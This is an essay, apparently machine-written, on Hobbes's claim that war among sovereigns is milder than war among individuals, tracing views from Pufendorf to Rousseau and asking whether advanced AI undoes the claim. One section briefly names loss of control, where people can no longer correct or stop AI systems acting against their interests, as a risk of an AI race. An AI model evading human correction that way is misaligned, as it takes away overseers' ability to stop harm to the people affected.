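# Hobbes's claim that anarchy among sovereigns is milder than among individuals, and whether advanced AI changes it

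## Hobbes's state of nature and the question about AI

Thomas Hobbes, an English philosopher who lived through the English Civil War, argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people without a government are at war with one another. This war, he thought, makes their lives so wretched that they have good reason to submit to an all-powerful ruler. Most of the book concerns rulers and their subjects, but Hobbes noticed that rulers have no government above them either. In two sentences of chapter 13, he described kings as permanently poised for war, then added the qualification that their hostility does not bring the same misery, because kings protect the work of their subjects.

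Advanced AI gives a new reason to ask whether the qualification is still true. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. The systems these races produce could change how states fight, how many people a war kills, how long leaders have to think in a crisis, and whether a state needs its population to work at all.

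The state of nature is the condition of people or states with no common power over them. Anarchy here means the absence of a government above the parties, not chaos. A sovereign is the person or assembly that holds supreme power in a state.

### The argument about individuals

Hobbes begins by claiming that people are roughly equal. Some are stronger or quicker than others, but this never makes them safe, because the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others. He thinks people are even more equal in mind, since prudence comes from experience, which everyone gains at the same rate. As proof, he half-jokingly offers the fact that nearly everyone is content with their own share of wisdom. His argument relies on everyone being about equally vulnerable.

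Because people are equal in ability, they have equal hope of getting what they want, so when two people want something they cannot both have, they become enemies. Someone who plants a field or builds a good house can expect others to join forces to take it, and perhaps to take his life or liberty as well. The robbers then face the same danger from others.

Hobbes names three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain, diffidence (his word for distrust) for safety, and glory for reputation, over trifles such as a word or a smile. Diffidence does most to make the war general, and Hobbes's argument does not require most people to be aggressive. A person who distrusts his neighbours does best to strike before they do, which Hobbes calls anticipation, and to go on mastering others until nobody left is strong enough to endanger him. Some people also enjoy conquest for its own sake,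 and they force the peaceable to expand too, because anyone who stood only on the defensive would not last long.

Scholars still disagree about what goes wrong among people in the state of nature, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*. These people may be shortsighted, or pride and envy may overrule the calmer judgement of at least some of them. Or they may all reason well but be caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each party's best move leaves all of them worse off than if they had cooperated. The prisoner's dilemma would carry over most easily to states, since a ruler whose good advisers correct his shortsightedness would still face it.

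Hobbes defines war more broadly than usual, as the "known disposition" to fight during all the time when there is no assurance to the contrary. He compares it to foul weather, which consists in an inclination to rain over many days rather than in a shower or two. Two neighbours who have never exchanged a blow are therefore at war if each knows that the other is ready to strike. A posture of war is this standing readiness to fight.

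The best-known passage of the book lists what people lose in such a condition. There is "no place for industry, because the fruit thereof is uncertain". Hobbes uses "industry" to mean productive work and all that depends on it. The losses he lists are farming, shipping and imported goods, comfortable buildings, machines for moving heavy things, geography, the reckoning of time, arts, letters and society. Worst of all are the continual fear and the danger of violent death, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". People would be poor even without constant killing, because nobody sows a crop that a stranger will probably eat. Hartwich (2026), in *Nasty, Brutish and Short-Sighted*, stresses that the state of nature destroys the conditions for productive life before it destroys life itself.

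Hobbes suggests that readers who doubt this look at their own habits. They arm themselves for a journey, lock their doors at night, and lock their chests even inside the house, although they have laws and officers to protect them. He also points to peoples in America who, he believed, had no government beyond the family, and to how people used to peaceful government live once a civil war breaks out.

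The same passions move people to leave the state of nature. They fear death, want a comfortable life and hope to earn one by their industry, and they can see by reasoning that each should give up his right to do anything he likes, provided that others do so too. Because a promise alone will not hold them to this, in chapter 17 of *Leviathan* Hobbes has them confer all their power and strength on one man or one assembly, which can then frighten everyone into keeping the peace and defend them against foreigners. They do this so that they can feed themselves and live contentedly "by their own industry". The industry that people lose under anarchy is thus a large part of what they get from a sovereign.

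Hobbes describes two ways a sovereign can come to power. In sovereignty by institution, people agree with one another to obey a common ruler. In sovereignty by acquisition, a conqueror spares the defeated on condition that they submit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hobbes thought the two equally legitimate because people submit out of fear in both cases, and because a government's legitimacy depends on whether it can protect those who have consented to obey it. Their duty to obey lasts only as long as the government protects them.

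### The posture of gladiators

In chapter 13, Hobbes anticipates the objection that there was never a war of every man against every man. He replies that even if there never was one, sovereigns have always lived in that condition. Grewal, in *The Domestic Analogy Revisited*, calls this Hobbes's only sure example. Because of their "independency", meaning that none of them answers to a higher power, kings are always suspicious of one another and stand "in the state and posture of gladiators", with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on each other. Hobbes explains that the weapons are forts, garrisons and guns on the frontiers, and the eyes are spies.

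By Hobbes's own definition this is war, even in a year without a battle. He had used the gladiator image in an earlier book, *On the Citizen*. Jaede (2015), in *Nature and Artifice in Hobbes's International Political Thought*, quotes the passage, in which Hobbes dismisses the objection that states are not always fighting, on the grounds that enemies also make truces. Elsewhere in *On the Citizen*, as Grewal notes, Hobbes calls a halt in the fighting an intermission rather than peace. During it, each side judges its safety by the other's strength and plans, not by any treaty.

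Hobbes then adds a qualification, writing of the kings: "But because they uphold thereby the industry of their subjects ..."

"Particular men" are individuals, and their "liberty" is the freedom of people who have no ruler, which Hobbes does not mean as praise. "That misery" is the poverty and fear he has just described, and "it" is the posture of war. The hardest word to interpret is "thereby". Rolf (2013), in *Order and Justice on an International Scale*, takes it to mean "by their posture of war", because the forts and garrisons that threaten the neighbours also shelter the fields behind them. Rolf mentions a rival reading by the international relations scholar Martin Wight, in which military rivalry itself feeds industry, since competition in armaments helps to keep people in work. Rolf's reading fits the chapter better, because Hobbes complains that nobody's work is secure in the state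 of nature and never complains there of a lack of jobs.

Rolf reads "industry" as broadly as the earlier list, saying that culture, science and commerce can flourish within states and that individuals can live in relative safety. This reading also fits what Hobbes later writes about the duties of rulers. A sovereign must procure the safety of the people, and The National Interest's *What Hobbes Really Said* points out that by safety Hobbes means the contentments of life that people gain by lawful work, as well as bare survival.

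Hobbes claims only that hostility between sovereigns does not lead to one particular kind of misery, because sovereigns uphold the industry of their subjects. He does not say that sovereigns are at peace, or that wars between them do little harm. His reason depends on what sovereigns do, so it could stop being true. If sovereigns could no longer uphold their subjects' industry, or no longer cared to, Hobbes would have no reason left in this sentence for treating states differently from individuals.

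Armitage (2006), in *Hobbes and the Foundations of Modern International Thought*, describes Hobbes's remarks on relations between states as scattered and terse. Writers who borrow Hobbes's picture of the state of nature can easily leave out his claim that anarchy is milder among sovereigns than among individuals. Watkin (2026), in *The State of Nature*, likens today's international stage to the condition Hobbes described, where force and fraud are virtues and the weak have no rights that the strong must respect, but does not mention this claim. Hartwich does mention it, and argues that two world wars proved Hobbes too hopeful.

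### Where the comparison with individuals breaks off

Scholars of international relations use the term "domestic analogy" for the comparison between people without a government and states without a world government. Rolf breaks Hobbes's argument about individuals into four steps, which show how far the analogy holds.

| Step | Individuals | Sovereigns, according to Hobbes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. There is anarchy | Yes | Yes |
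| 2. Anarchy is a state of war | Yes | Yes, the posture of gladiators |
| 3. That war is intolerable | Yes | No, because industry continues |
| 4. So the parties submit to a common authority | Yes | Does not follow |

If states did not live in anarchy, the analogy would fail at once, and Rolf would call it void. If the first three steps all held for states, the analogy would be complete, and states would have the same reason as individuals to accept a ruler over them. Hobbes's own version is partial. He accepts the first two steps for sovereigns but, with the qualification, denies the third, and he never proposed a world government. Grewal reaches a similar result, arguing that Hobbes applies the analogy to the problem of anarchy but not to the solution.

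The difficulty with the third step is who has to find the war intolerable. In the state of nature, the people who suffer from the war also decide to end it. Among states, the sovereign decides, while the subjects do much of the suffering. A king could tolerate a war that farmers found unbearable, and in his qualification Hobbes assumes that a king has reason to care about the difference.

Rolf thinks the third step has become much harder to deny since 1651, partly because of total war and nuclear weapons. AI reopens the same question in more than one way.

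### Four ways AI might make the war intolerable

Writers on AI and international security focus mostly on arms races and the balance of power. There are four plausible connections between their arguments and Hobbes's qualification, all of them inferences.

Superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, might give a state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They conclude that a race to build it would raise the risk of war between great powers and the risk of loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* adds that states may race even when catastrophe is likely,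 because certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty look worse to them.

Chapter 17 of *Leviathan* helps to explain why such a prize would be dangerous. Hobbes argues that small bands give their members no security because a small addition to either side is enough to win, which tempts that side to attack. A group is large enough when an enemy's advantage is no longer obvious enough for it to risk an attack. If a single AI system could decide a war, great powers would be as insecure as small bands. Yet defeat alone would not amount to the misery of the state of nature, because a beaten people can submit to the victor and go back to work, as in sovereignty by acquisition.

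Submission would not protect a population if the conflict itself were fatal. A weapon designed with AI, or an AI system beyond human control, might kill or disempower most of a population, leaving little industry for any sovereign to uphold. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on the contest to build AI with general abilities, chiefly between the United States and China. One question in the papers is whether such AI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive power. If it did the latter, Hobbes's premise that even the weakest individual can kill the strongest would start to hold for states as well.

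AI might also make events move too fast for rulers to manage. Hobbes's sovereigns, who watch each other like gladiators, can wait as long as each would see an attack coming. Forts gave kings time by delaying invaders, and spies gave them warning. If AI cut the time for a decision from months to days or minutes, a government that waited might lose its chance to respond. Anticipation would then be as reasonable for a state as it is for a lone person in the state of nature.

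The remaining possibility is that AI changes rulers' motives, even if war gets no worse. In chapter 19 Hobbes writes that a monarch's riches, power and honour come only from those of his subjects, and that no king can be rich or secure if his people are poor or too weak to fight. He is comparing monarchy with other forms of government, but the remark also implies that a king has a selfish reason to protect his subjects' industry. A ruler whose machines did the farming, building and fighting would no longer have that reason, and could let his subjects go hungry while guarding his frontiers as well as before.

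## Why Hobbes thought war among sovereigns less miserable, 1640–1681

Hobbes defends his qualification in half a sentence and never returns to it at length. His other reasons are scattered through books mostly about other subjects. He set out his political theory three times, in *The Elements of Law* (1640), *De Cive* (*On the Citizen*, 1642) and *Leviathan*. In old age he wrote *Behemoth*, a history of the English Civil War, and *A Dialogue between a Philosopher and a Student of the Common Laws*, which discusses the king's powers. The *Dialogue* was published in 1681, after his death, and *The English Works of Thomas Hobbes of Malmesbury* prints it in the same volume as *Behemoth*.

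These books suggest four reasons why war among sovereigns might hurt people less than war among individuals. Soldiers can do the fighting for everyone else, an attacker can seldom be sure of winning, conquest is usually a bad way to get rich, and people can survive the end of their state. Hobbes also provides much of the evidence against each reason.

### Fields behind the frontier

In chapter 30 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes explains why people should pay taxes. A man has to work to live, but he may also have to fight to keep what he has earned. He can build with one hand and hold a sword in the other, as the Jews did when they rebuilt the Temple after their captivity, or he can pay others to fight for him. Taxes are the wages of those who "hold the public sword to defend private men" in their trades.

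A person in the state of nature gets little work done because he must also guard himself. A sovereign gives these two jobs to different people, so farmers can farm while a garrison watches the frontier. Individuals without a government could hardly arrange this among themselves, because any guard they hired would be another armed man to fear.

Hobbes expects most subjects to stay out of battle. In chapter 21 he lets a man ordered to fight send a capable substitute, and he makes allowance for natural timidity. He requires everyone able to bear arms to help only when the defence of the state needs all of them at once. In the same chapter he places the danger at the country's borders, where independent states live "upon the confines of battle".

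In *De Cive*, Hobbes connects this defence with industry. He writes that a ruler can do no more for his subjects' happiness in this life than keep them from foreign and civil war, so that they can quietly enjoy the wealth their own industry has brought them. To do this, the ruler needs spies, soldiers, forts and money before any danger appears. Hobbes compares a ruler who waits to a peasant who has never learned to fence and moves his shield to wherever the last blow landed.

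Hobbes never says outright that wars stay at the frontier, and he knew of armies that had crossed it. As Jaede notes, *Behemoth* describes the Scots marching into northern England before the civil war, announcing all the way that they would do the country no damage. They wanted to petition the king, and plunder would not have helped them. The farmers along the road were protected by the invaders' motives rather than by forts.

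Defence costs money even in peacetime. Hobbes writes in chapter 24 that states "can endure no diet" because their expenses depend on events abroad and on their neighbours' appetites. If a neighbour doubles his army, farmers may have to pay higher taxes.

### Two readings of "thereby"

These passages help clarify the word "thereby" in the qualification. Rolf takes it to mean that the armed posture itself protects industry. It could also mean, more loosely, that sovereigns protect industry with laws and courts while they stand armed. If Rolf is right, a king who pulled down his forts would expose his subjects' fields to attack, whereas on the looser reading he would only save them money.

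Much of what Hobbes says about prosperity fits the looser reading, because it concerns what the sovereign does at home rather than guns on the frontier. In chapter 24 the sovereign creates property by distributing land, lays down how people may make contracts, and coins money. In chapter 30 Hobbes wants laws that encourage shipping, farming, fishing and manufacture.

In *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, the international relations scholar Hedley Bull (1981) writes that the sovereigns who make social life possible within their states also create the anarchy among them. Hobbes perhaps thought domestic order was worth that anarchy. This interpretation does not depend on forts protecting farmland. Bull thinks all-powerful rulers make peace between countries harder to achieve, and that Hobbes accepted this because he believed civil war to be more terrible than war between states.

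Bull supports the point by imagining that all states agreed to give up their armies. Each would still want enough armed men to keep order at home, and these men would then matter in its relations with other states, so the old dangers would return. Few people would choose to live in a society without such forces to escape those dangers.

Hobbes's own words better support Rolf's reading. In both the passage on taxes and the chapter of *De Cive* on forts, Hobbes treats military defence as part of what lets people work. But the two readings differ less than they seem to because, as Bull points out, Hobbes regards the sword of justice and the sword of defence as the same sword. A sovereign needs armed men both to hold a frontier and to enforce contracts.

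The choice between Rolf's and Bull's interpretations matters more if weapons change. If an enemy could ruin the fields without first getting past the forts, the armed posture would no longer protect industry, and Hobbes's "thereby" would be false in Rolf's sense, though courts and markets might still work behind the forts. On Bull's interpretation, anarchy would then do more harm, and people would have to ask again whether that harm was worth accepting.

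### Why equality might calm states

Jaede also argues that rough equality discourages war among states, although it causes war among individuals, an explanation he believes earlier scholars had not considered. People's natural equality makes them attack each other out of distrust. States can be equal too, but their equality is artificial, because a state's strength comes from the number of subjects who obey its ruler. Two states with similar numbers of obedient subjects are about equally strong, so neither can expect an easy victory.

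His main evidence is that Hobbes argues in all three of his political works that small bands are not safe. In the *Elements*, as Jaede quotes it, the group must be so large that a few extra men would give an enemy "no certain and sensible advantage". In *Leviathan*, the enemy's advantage must not be "of so visible and conspicuous moment" that he decides to attack.

These passages are about founding a state, but Jaede applies them to states that already exist. Another remark, in chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, makes this reasonable. Hobbes says that a family with no ruler above it is properly a commonwealth, his word for a state, only if it is too strong for anyone to subdue "without the hazard of war". By this definition, every state is at least somewhat risky to attack.

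Equality seems to deter an attack only if the victim can still fight after the first blow. That would explain why it works in opposite directions among individuals and among sovereigns, though Jaede does not put it this way. A person can kill a stronger enemy by a secret plot, so whoever waits may never get a chance to hit back, and being equal to his enemy does not protect him. An invading army usually meets another army, and if the two are well matched, the invader may lose the war.

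The *Dialogue* gives a harsher picture. The philosopher asks what hope there is of constant peace between nations, and the lawyer replies that they cannot expect it, because nobody above them can punish wrongdoing. He says fear of each other may hold them back for a while, but they will invade "upon every visible advantage". The most visible advantage comes when one nation obeys its king and the other does not. The lawyer often loses the argument, but here Hobbes has the philosopher agree with him.

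Jaede thinks this remark supports him, since it implies that peace lasts while each state is well ordered and strong enough to deter the others. He is right about deterrence, because in the *Dialogue*, as in *Leviathan*, rulers attack when they see an advantage. But he also concludes that states could have largely peaceful relations, and the word "every" nearly rules that out. An equality that rests on obedience can disappear as soon as one side has a rebellion. It can also disappear when one side runs out of money, since the philosopher says that an empty treasury invites neighbouring kings to encroach.

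Equal sovereigns also try to shift the balance of power. In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes describes kingdoms that expand because they fear invasion and that try to weaken their neighbours by open force and secret arts. In *De Cive* he comes close to making this a duty, since he holds that rulers must do what they can to prevent the evils they suspect. In chapter 29 of *Leviathan* he cites the pope's support for Thomas Becket against Henry II and French support for the barons against King John. The *Dialogue* therefore supports expecting only a truce between well-run equals, while each waits for the other's next revolt.

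Bull takes almost the opposite view to Jaede. He argues that anarchy is intolerable for individuals because they are all equally vulnerable, but that states are vulnerable to different degrees. Great powers are safer than small ones, and islands have at times been safer than countries with land frontiers. He calls this inequality a basic condition of the order that has developed among states.

Both could be right if Jaede's equality holds among the main rivals and Bull's inequality holds between them and everyone else. But then Jaede's argument doesn't apply to a small country facing a large one. The large country's advantage is always visible, so the small one would have to find allies or submit.

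### Why conquest seldom pays

Deterrence would matter less if rulers had little to gain from winning. In *De Cive*, Hobbes compares war for profit to a throw of the dice, by which many people lose their estates and few improve them. He admits that Rome and Athens were great exceptions, taking so much in spoils, tribute and land that they could stop taxing the poor and hand out money and land to them. But he doesn't treat their success as a general rule, and advises rulers to rely on the produce of land and sea, on labour and on thrift. He says that even a city on an island with room only for houses can grow rich by trade and handicrafts alone.

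Jaede finds the same preference for trade in *Leviathan*, but this goes beyond the text. In chapter 24, Hobbes says that a state can obtain foreign goods by exchange, just war or labour, and does not rank them. He does add that some states with hardly any land have increased their power by transporting goods and selling products made from imported materials. His claim that war is a bad bet comes from *De Cive*.

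A king who wants glory may not care about the losses of war, so Hobbes tries to persuade him that he will lose the glory as well. In the *Elements*, as Jaede quotes it, Hobbes warns that states which love war for its own sake will ruin themselves unless they are luckier than they have reason to expect. In *Leviathan*, he lists a "bulimia" for new territory among the diseases of a state. He says that badly joined conquests are often safer to lose than to keep, and compares them to wens, or growths on the skin.

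In the *Dialogue*, the lawyer says that kings who imitate Alexander the Great march back and forth on a plank balanced on its middle, so that one end rises as the other falls. He says their subjects do not always have "the most comfortable lives". Jaede adds that Hobbes knew of safer ways for a monarch to distinguish himself, such as music and poetry.

Hobbes would not have needed to give all this advice if rulers already followed it. The philosopher in the *Dialogue* even sees some good in old statutes that stopped kings from raising money without Parliament, because they hinder a king who would spend his subjects' lives and property "for the glory of conquest". He still thinks a king may ignore them when he has to defend his people. This is a surprising concession from a defender of absolute power, and it suggests Hobbes did not expect prudence to restrain every king.

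The advice also assumes that people can find land and work without fighting for them. In chapter 30, Hobbes suggests sending the growing number of poor to thinly settled countries, where they must not exterminate the inhabitants but may make them live closer together. He says that when the whole world is too full, the last remedy is war, which provides for everyone "by victory or death".

### How a people can outlive its state

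If deterrence and prudence both fail, a state may lose a war completely. Jaede notes that Hobbes, in the *Elements*, compares the end of a state by foreign invasion to a violent death. In chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes writes that once the enemy has won a final victory and the state's forces can no longer keep the field, the state dissolves and its subjects may protect themselves as they think best.

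They may do so by obeying the enemy. Jaede describes Hobbes's states as things people can take apart and put together again. The subjects of the old state become separate individuals, submit to the victor, and so become members of his state. A person who has died cannot be remade, and this may be the greatest difference between a war of states and a war of individuals.

Hobbes sets out the terms of sovereignty by acquisition in chapters 20 and 21. A conqueror gains the right to rule through an agreement, not through victory alone. The defeated person promises to obey, and the conqueror leaves him his life and the liberty of his body. Hobbes says a captive in chains has made no such promise and may justly kill his master and escape. A conqueror who wants subjects therefore has to trust them enough to let them move freely, which they also need to do in order to work.

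Once a conquered people have submitted, the conqueror has the same rights over them as over his other subjects. Hobbes thinks it ignorant to demand more of a nation because it lost a war. He praises the Romans for giving some conquered peoples privileges and the name of Romans. In *De Cive* he adds a selfish motive: conquerors want subjects who are strong in body and mind because such subjects can serve them better.

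Many wars end before either state has fallen. In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that a weaker prince who accepts a bad peace out of fear must keep it, unless some new and just cause of fear arises. A defeated king may thus lose some of his land while his remaining subjects go on working as before.

But the victor does not have to offer terms, and an enemy who surrenders without a promise of his life has no claim to it. At the end of chapter 28, Hobbes writes that a victor does not distinguish the guilty from the innocent among his enemies, and shows mercy only so far as it benefits his own people. Chapter 24 offers the losing side only weak assurance. Hobbes believes the Jews exterminated the old inhabitants of the Promised Land, but he says that conquerors do not always do this, and that many let people keep their estates, as William the Conqueror did in England.

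### Submitting to a conqueror of the world

If people may submit to any victor who will protect them, it is unclear why they should resist one who is about to conquer the whole world, and Bull can find no good reason in Hobbes. Other writers have appealed to the balance of power, the public law of Europe or the right of nations to independence, but Hobbes does not. If a new Alexander had nearly won, and other governments could no longer protect anyone, a consistent follower of Hobbes would have to submit.

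The *Dialogue* comes close to this question when the lawyer reports that, before the civil war, people asked how an enemy could treat them worse than a king who took whatever he pleased. The philosopher replies that they should remember the Norman Conquest, when an Englishman who grumbled about his base work got only the answer "thou art but an Englishman" from his masters. Bull thinks this is a good reply, but not one that Hobbes could have drawn from the argument of *Leviathan*.

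Bull is slightly too severe here. In chapter 19 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes admits that strangers commonly undervalue one another and that a foreign king may therefore oppress his new subjects, though he blames this on unskilful government. Subjects thus have some reason to fear a foreign conqueror. Hobbes also requires them to help defend their own state for as long as it can protect them. He gives them no reason to keep fighting after that, even if the conqueror has taken every other country as well.

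According to Bull, Hobbes does not seem to have thought of a contract among sovereigns to set up a ruler over themselves, or of one among all the people in the world. Critics have often said that his own premises commit him to such a contract. Bull doubts this, because individuals form states partly to defend themselves against outsiders, and mankind as a whole has no outside enemy.

Sovereigns can still follow what Hobbes calls the laws of nature, which are rules that anyone who wants peace has reason to follow. Under these rules, rulers should seek peace where they can, keep their agreements, leave envoys unharmed and accept arbitration. Bull calls the rules the lifeline of states under anarchy, but adds that a ruler has to follow them only when it is safe.

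### Cromwell in Ireland

In 1649 Oliver Cromwell took an English army to Ireland. Hobbes writes in *Behemoth*, as quoted by Jaede, that Cromwell subdued the country "with extraordinary diligence and horrid executions" and had "killed or exterminated a great part of them". In the seventeenth century "exterminate" could also mean to drive people out, so Hobbes may mean that Cromwell killed some and expelled others. Either way, a great part of the population did not go back to work under a new ruler.

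One could reply that this was not a war between sovereigns. The kings of England had also ruled Ireland, and Parliament regarded the Irish as rebels. In chapter 28, Hobbes allows a state to punish rebels as enemies and extend its vengeance to their descendants "to the third and fourth generation". If the war in Ireland was a rebellion, it belongs with the civil wars that Hobbes thought the worst, and his qualification does not apply to it.

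This reply preserves the qualification as worded, but little of the reassurance it offered. The people Cromwell killed were no better off because an Englishman might call them rebels. A foreign conqueror could do the same, and Hobbes's account of the rights of victors would not forbid it.

Jaede notes that a speaker in *Behemoth* blames the misery of this war on the influence of religious doctrines. If that is the explanation, religious belief outweighed the prudent reasons a conqueror had to spare useful subjects. But a conqueror might also have had prudent reasons to kill. In chapter 24, Hobbes defines colonies as groups of settlers sent to a country that either had no inhabitants or was "made void then by war". A victor who wants the land for his own people may have little use for those who already live there, so submitting may not save them from being killed or driven out.

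### What the qualification depends on

One may object that Hobbes wrote too little about relations between states for anyone to build a theory on it. He opens the *Elements* by saying that his subject depends on understanding human nature and the body politic. He mentions the law of nations only in the book's last sentence, which Armitage calls an afterthought, and there he merely equates it with the law of nature. At the end of chapter 30 of *Leviathan*, he repeats this and says that he need not discuss the duties of sovereigns to one another. Bull, who takes Hobbes seriously as a thinker about international politics, still says that the subject is only a small part of his philosophy.

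Armitage adds that scholars adopted Hobbes as the theorist of international anarchy only recently, but he finds more subtlety in Hobbes's writings as a whole than most accounts suggest. Jaede thinks Hobbes did not need a separate theory, because in ordinary times foreign policy is a matter of a ruler's prudence, and after a conquest Hobbes's usual account of protection and obedience applies.

This is a good objection to anyone who claims to find a finished system in these remarks, but it is weaker against the narrower question of what would have to be true for the qualification to hold. Hobbes never drew up the following list, and several of the conditions come from passages about taxes or the founding of states.

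- Armed forces can keep an enemy away from most people's homes and work, at a cost those people can bear.
- No state sees a clear chance of winning, either because its rival is weak or divided, or because a first blow would decide the war.
- Rulers can usually gain more from labour and trade than from conquest, and are prudent enough to see it.
- A defeated people can survive the war and submit to a victor who wants them as living subjects.
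- Sovereigns have a reason to care whether their subjects can work.

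## Later philosophers and the record of wars, to 1945

Samuel Pufendorf, a German jurist who built on Hobbes's work, accepted his claim that anarchy is milder among sovereigns. In a sentence that Rolf quotes, Pufendorf writes that the state of nature among states "lacks those inconveniences" found in a pure state of nature, where there are no governments at all. *International Anarchy Reconsidered* (Balatsos, 2024) cites Cornelia Navari's view that only Pufendorf tried to turn Hobbes into a theory of international relations. But Pufendorf's sentence only repeats Hobbes's conclusion, and other writers had to explain it.

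Rolf sorts their explanations into three theses. The self-sufficiency thesis holds that states need each other less than people do, the invulnerability thesis holds that states are harder to destroy, and the inequality thesis holds that some states are much safer than others. Jean-Jacques Rousseau rejected the whole idea and thought states had made war far worse. Since this is partly a dispute about facts, the wars up to 1945 can help settle it.

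### Whether states can do without each other

Emer de Vattel, a Swiss jurist, gave the economic explanation in *The Law of Nations* (1758). He argued that a person alone can accomplish little and could scarcely get on without civil society. Once enough people have united under a government, however, they can provide for most of their own needs and need the help of other states much less. He concluded that nations need a common society far less than individuals do. Spinoza had already written in *Political Treatise* (1677) that people can hardly stay alive or cultivate their minds without mutual aid. Hegel later described states as wholes that satisfy their needs internally.

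If Vattel is right, a state whose neighbours are all enemies suffers much less than a person in the same position, because the state only goes without luxuries such as wine and silk, whereas the person may starve.

Rolf warns against putting much weight on this, because Hobbes himself thought that only a very large country could produce everything it needed. Rousseau reversed the comparison. In a passage Rolf quotes, Rousseau says that a man depends more on the earth's produce than on other people's care, whereas states have much closer relations with one another than individuals do, even if each state could survive alone. Elsewhere in the same essay he gives as a reason that a man's strength and appetite have natural limits, but a state can always grow. Its rulers can tell whether it is strong only by looking at its neighbours, and they will feel unsafe as long as any neighbour is stronger.

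Balatsos gives trade the opposite role from the one Vattel gives it. He thinks that sovereigns make trade possible and that trade then gives them a reason to cooperate. He points to *The Elements of Law*, where Hobbes makes it a law of nature to allow commerce to everyone equally, since a man who refuses one person what he grants another declares that he hates the person he refuses. Yet Hobbes illustrates this law with a war, saying that the Peloponnesian War would not have begun if the Athenians had let their neighbours from Megara trade in their ports. States that depend on trade have more to lose by fighting, but also more to fight about. According to Grewal, Montesquieu, Hume and Adam Smith expected commerce to calm relations between states, while other eighteenth-century writers feared that commercial rivalry would lead to greater violence.

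By 1914 the self-sufficiency thesis no longer held for the most industrialized countries. Germany imported about a third of its food, and the British navy cut off much of this during the First World War. In December 1918 German health officials blamed the blockade for about 763,000 civilian deaths, though a later study estimated about 424,000. These people died even though the German army had kept enemy troops out of almost all of Germany.

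### Whether states are harder to kill

Spinoza agrees with Hobbes that two states face each other as two men do in the state of nature, except that a state can guard itself against being overpowered. A man cannot do this because he has to sleep every day, is often ill or grieving, and eventually grows old. In a state, some people can keep watch while others sleep, and younger soldiers replace old ones.

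Spinoza does not think this makes states friendly. He calls them enemies by nature, and says one state can start a war alone, but peace needs the agreement of two. An alliance lasts only as long as the fear or hope that led to it, and either party may leave once its reason for joining has gone. He also limits his exception. A state is its own master only so far as it can protect itself, and one that fears a stronger neighbour or needs its help is under that neighbour's control. His argument therefore works best for states that are fairly strong.

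Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who had fought Napoleon, supplied the military side of the explanation in *On War* (1832). Bull takes two points from him. The first is that war is always a series of separate blows, and the parties can think again after each one. The second is that its results are never final. A defeated state may find its defeat "a passing evil that can be remedied", whereas a murdered man cannot recover. Clausewitz had seen Prussia recover from such a defeat. Napoleon destroyed its army in 1806 and took about half of its territory the next year, but Prussian troops were in Paris by 1814.

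Bull and Clausewitz are discussing the safety of states, but Hobbes's qualification concerns the lives of their subjects. Rolf notices this difficulty in a footnote. Very few states have ever died if a state is its population, but many have if it is its territory or its ruler. Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up all of Poland by 1795, and the Polish state disappeared while most Poles went on farming the same land. A state can also survive a war that kills a large part of its people. A test of the invulnerability thesis therefore has to count both the deaths of states and the deaths of people.

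### Whether unequal danger makes anarchy milder

The inequality thesis rests on Bull's observation that some states are more vulnerable than others. Besides great powers and islands, he mentions Canada, which people between the wars compared to a fireproof house, and contrasts it with Belgium and Holland, which lay in the front line. Rolf quotes the philosopher Chiara Bottici, who says that the analogy between people and states fails here because fear of violent death is not spread equally among states. Individuals all have reason to accept a ruler because they are all afraid, but the states with the most power to create a common ruler have the least need of one.

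This explains well why states have never submitted to a common government. It also explains why anarchy is less miserable for strong states, but it does not apply to weaker ones like Belgium, which gained nothing from Canada's safety. German armies crossed Belgium in 1914 and again in 1940, mainly to reach France.

### Rousseau's reply

Rousseau wrote two essays on war in the 1750s. Their translator, C. E. Vaughan, dates them in a 1917 introduction reprinted in Liberty Fund's *Rousseau on War*. He places the essay on a European federation in 1756 and *The State of War*, which was not published until 1896, probably a few years earlier.

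Rousseau, in *Fragments of an Essay on The State of War*, begins with a reader who has just closed a book on law and justice, full of admiration for political institutions. The reader walks outside and sees starving crowds, burning fields, sacked towns and ten thousand dead. Rousseau traces this to the contradiction that individuals live under law while their nations live in the state of nature. He thinks this mixture is worse than either condition alone, because we suffer the evils of both without the security of either. A prince whom nobody controls calls his use of force law when it is against his subjects and reason of state when it is against foreigners.

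In his essay on federation, *A Lasting Peace*, Rousseau argues that people took every precaution against private wars "only to kindle national wars a thousand times more terrible". He says that by joining one group, they declared themselves enemies of the rest of mankind. In his view, they should either have gone on to unite the nations or never have formed them.

Rousseau also disputes Hobbes's "thereby" with an argument about peacetime. He says a government has to give defence much of the attention it owes to its people's welfare. Hobbes counted forts and garrisons as part of what lets farmers work, while Rousseau saw them as a loss that each country bears because its neighbours bear it too. Both views can be true, because a fort is worth its cost to the people behind it as long as the neighbours have an army, but everyone would be richer if no country had an army.

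Rousseau and Hobbes also start from different pictures of life without government. Rousseau defines war as a settled intention to destroy or weaken an enemy state, so only "public persons" can wage it, not individuals. For him, solitary people may quarrel but have no lasting enemies. If the state of nature was fairly peaceful, even moderate wars between states would leave people worse off, but if it was as violent as Hobbes believed, people might be better off under states despite very destructive wars.

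Grewal, following the historian Richard Tuck, explains that this is a serious problem for Hobbes, because a sovereign who rescues people from one state of nature only to drag them into another has not given them the protection they obeyed him for. Grewal suggests that Rousseau, more than Hobbes, originated the "Hobbesian" view that states live in unrestrained anarchy. He adds that Rousseau was attacking the monarchies of his day, which were strong but badly ordered. Rousseau hoped for better from other governments. According to Vaughan, he said late in life that nations would fight much less than kings, because kings fight from pride and nations would fight only for large and real interests.

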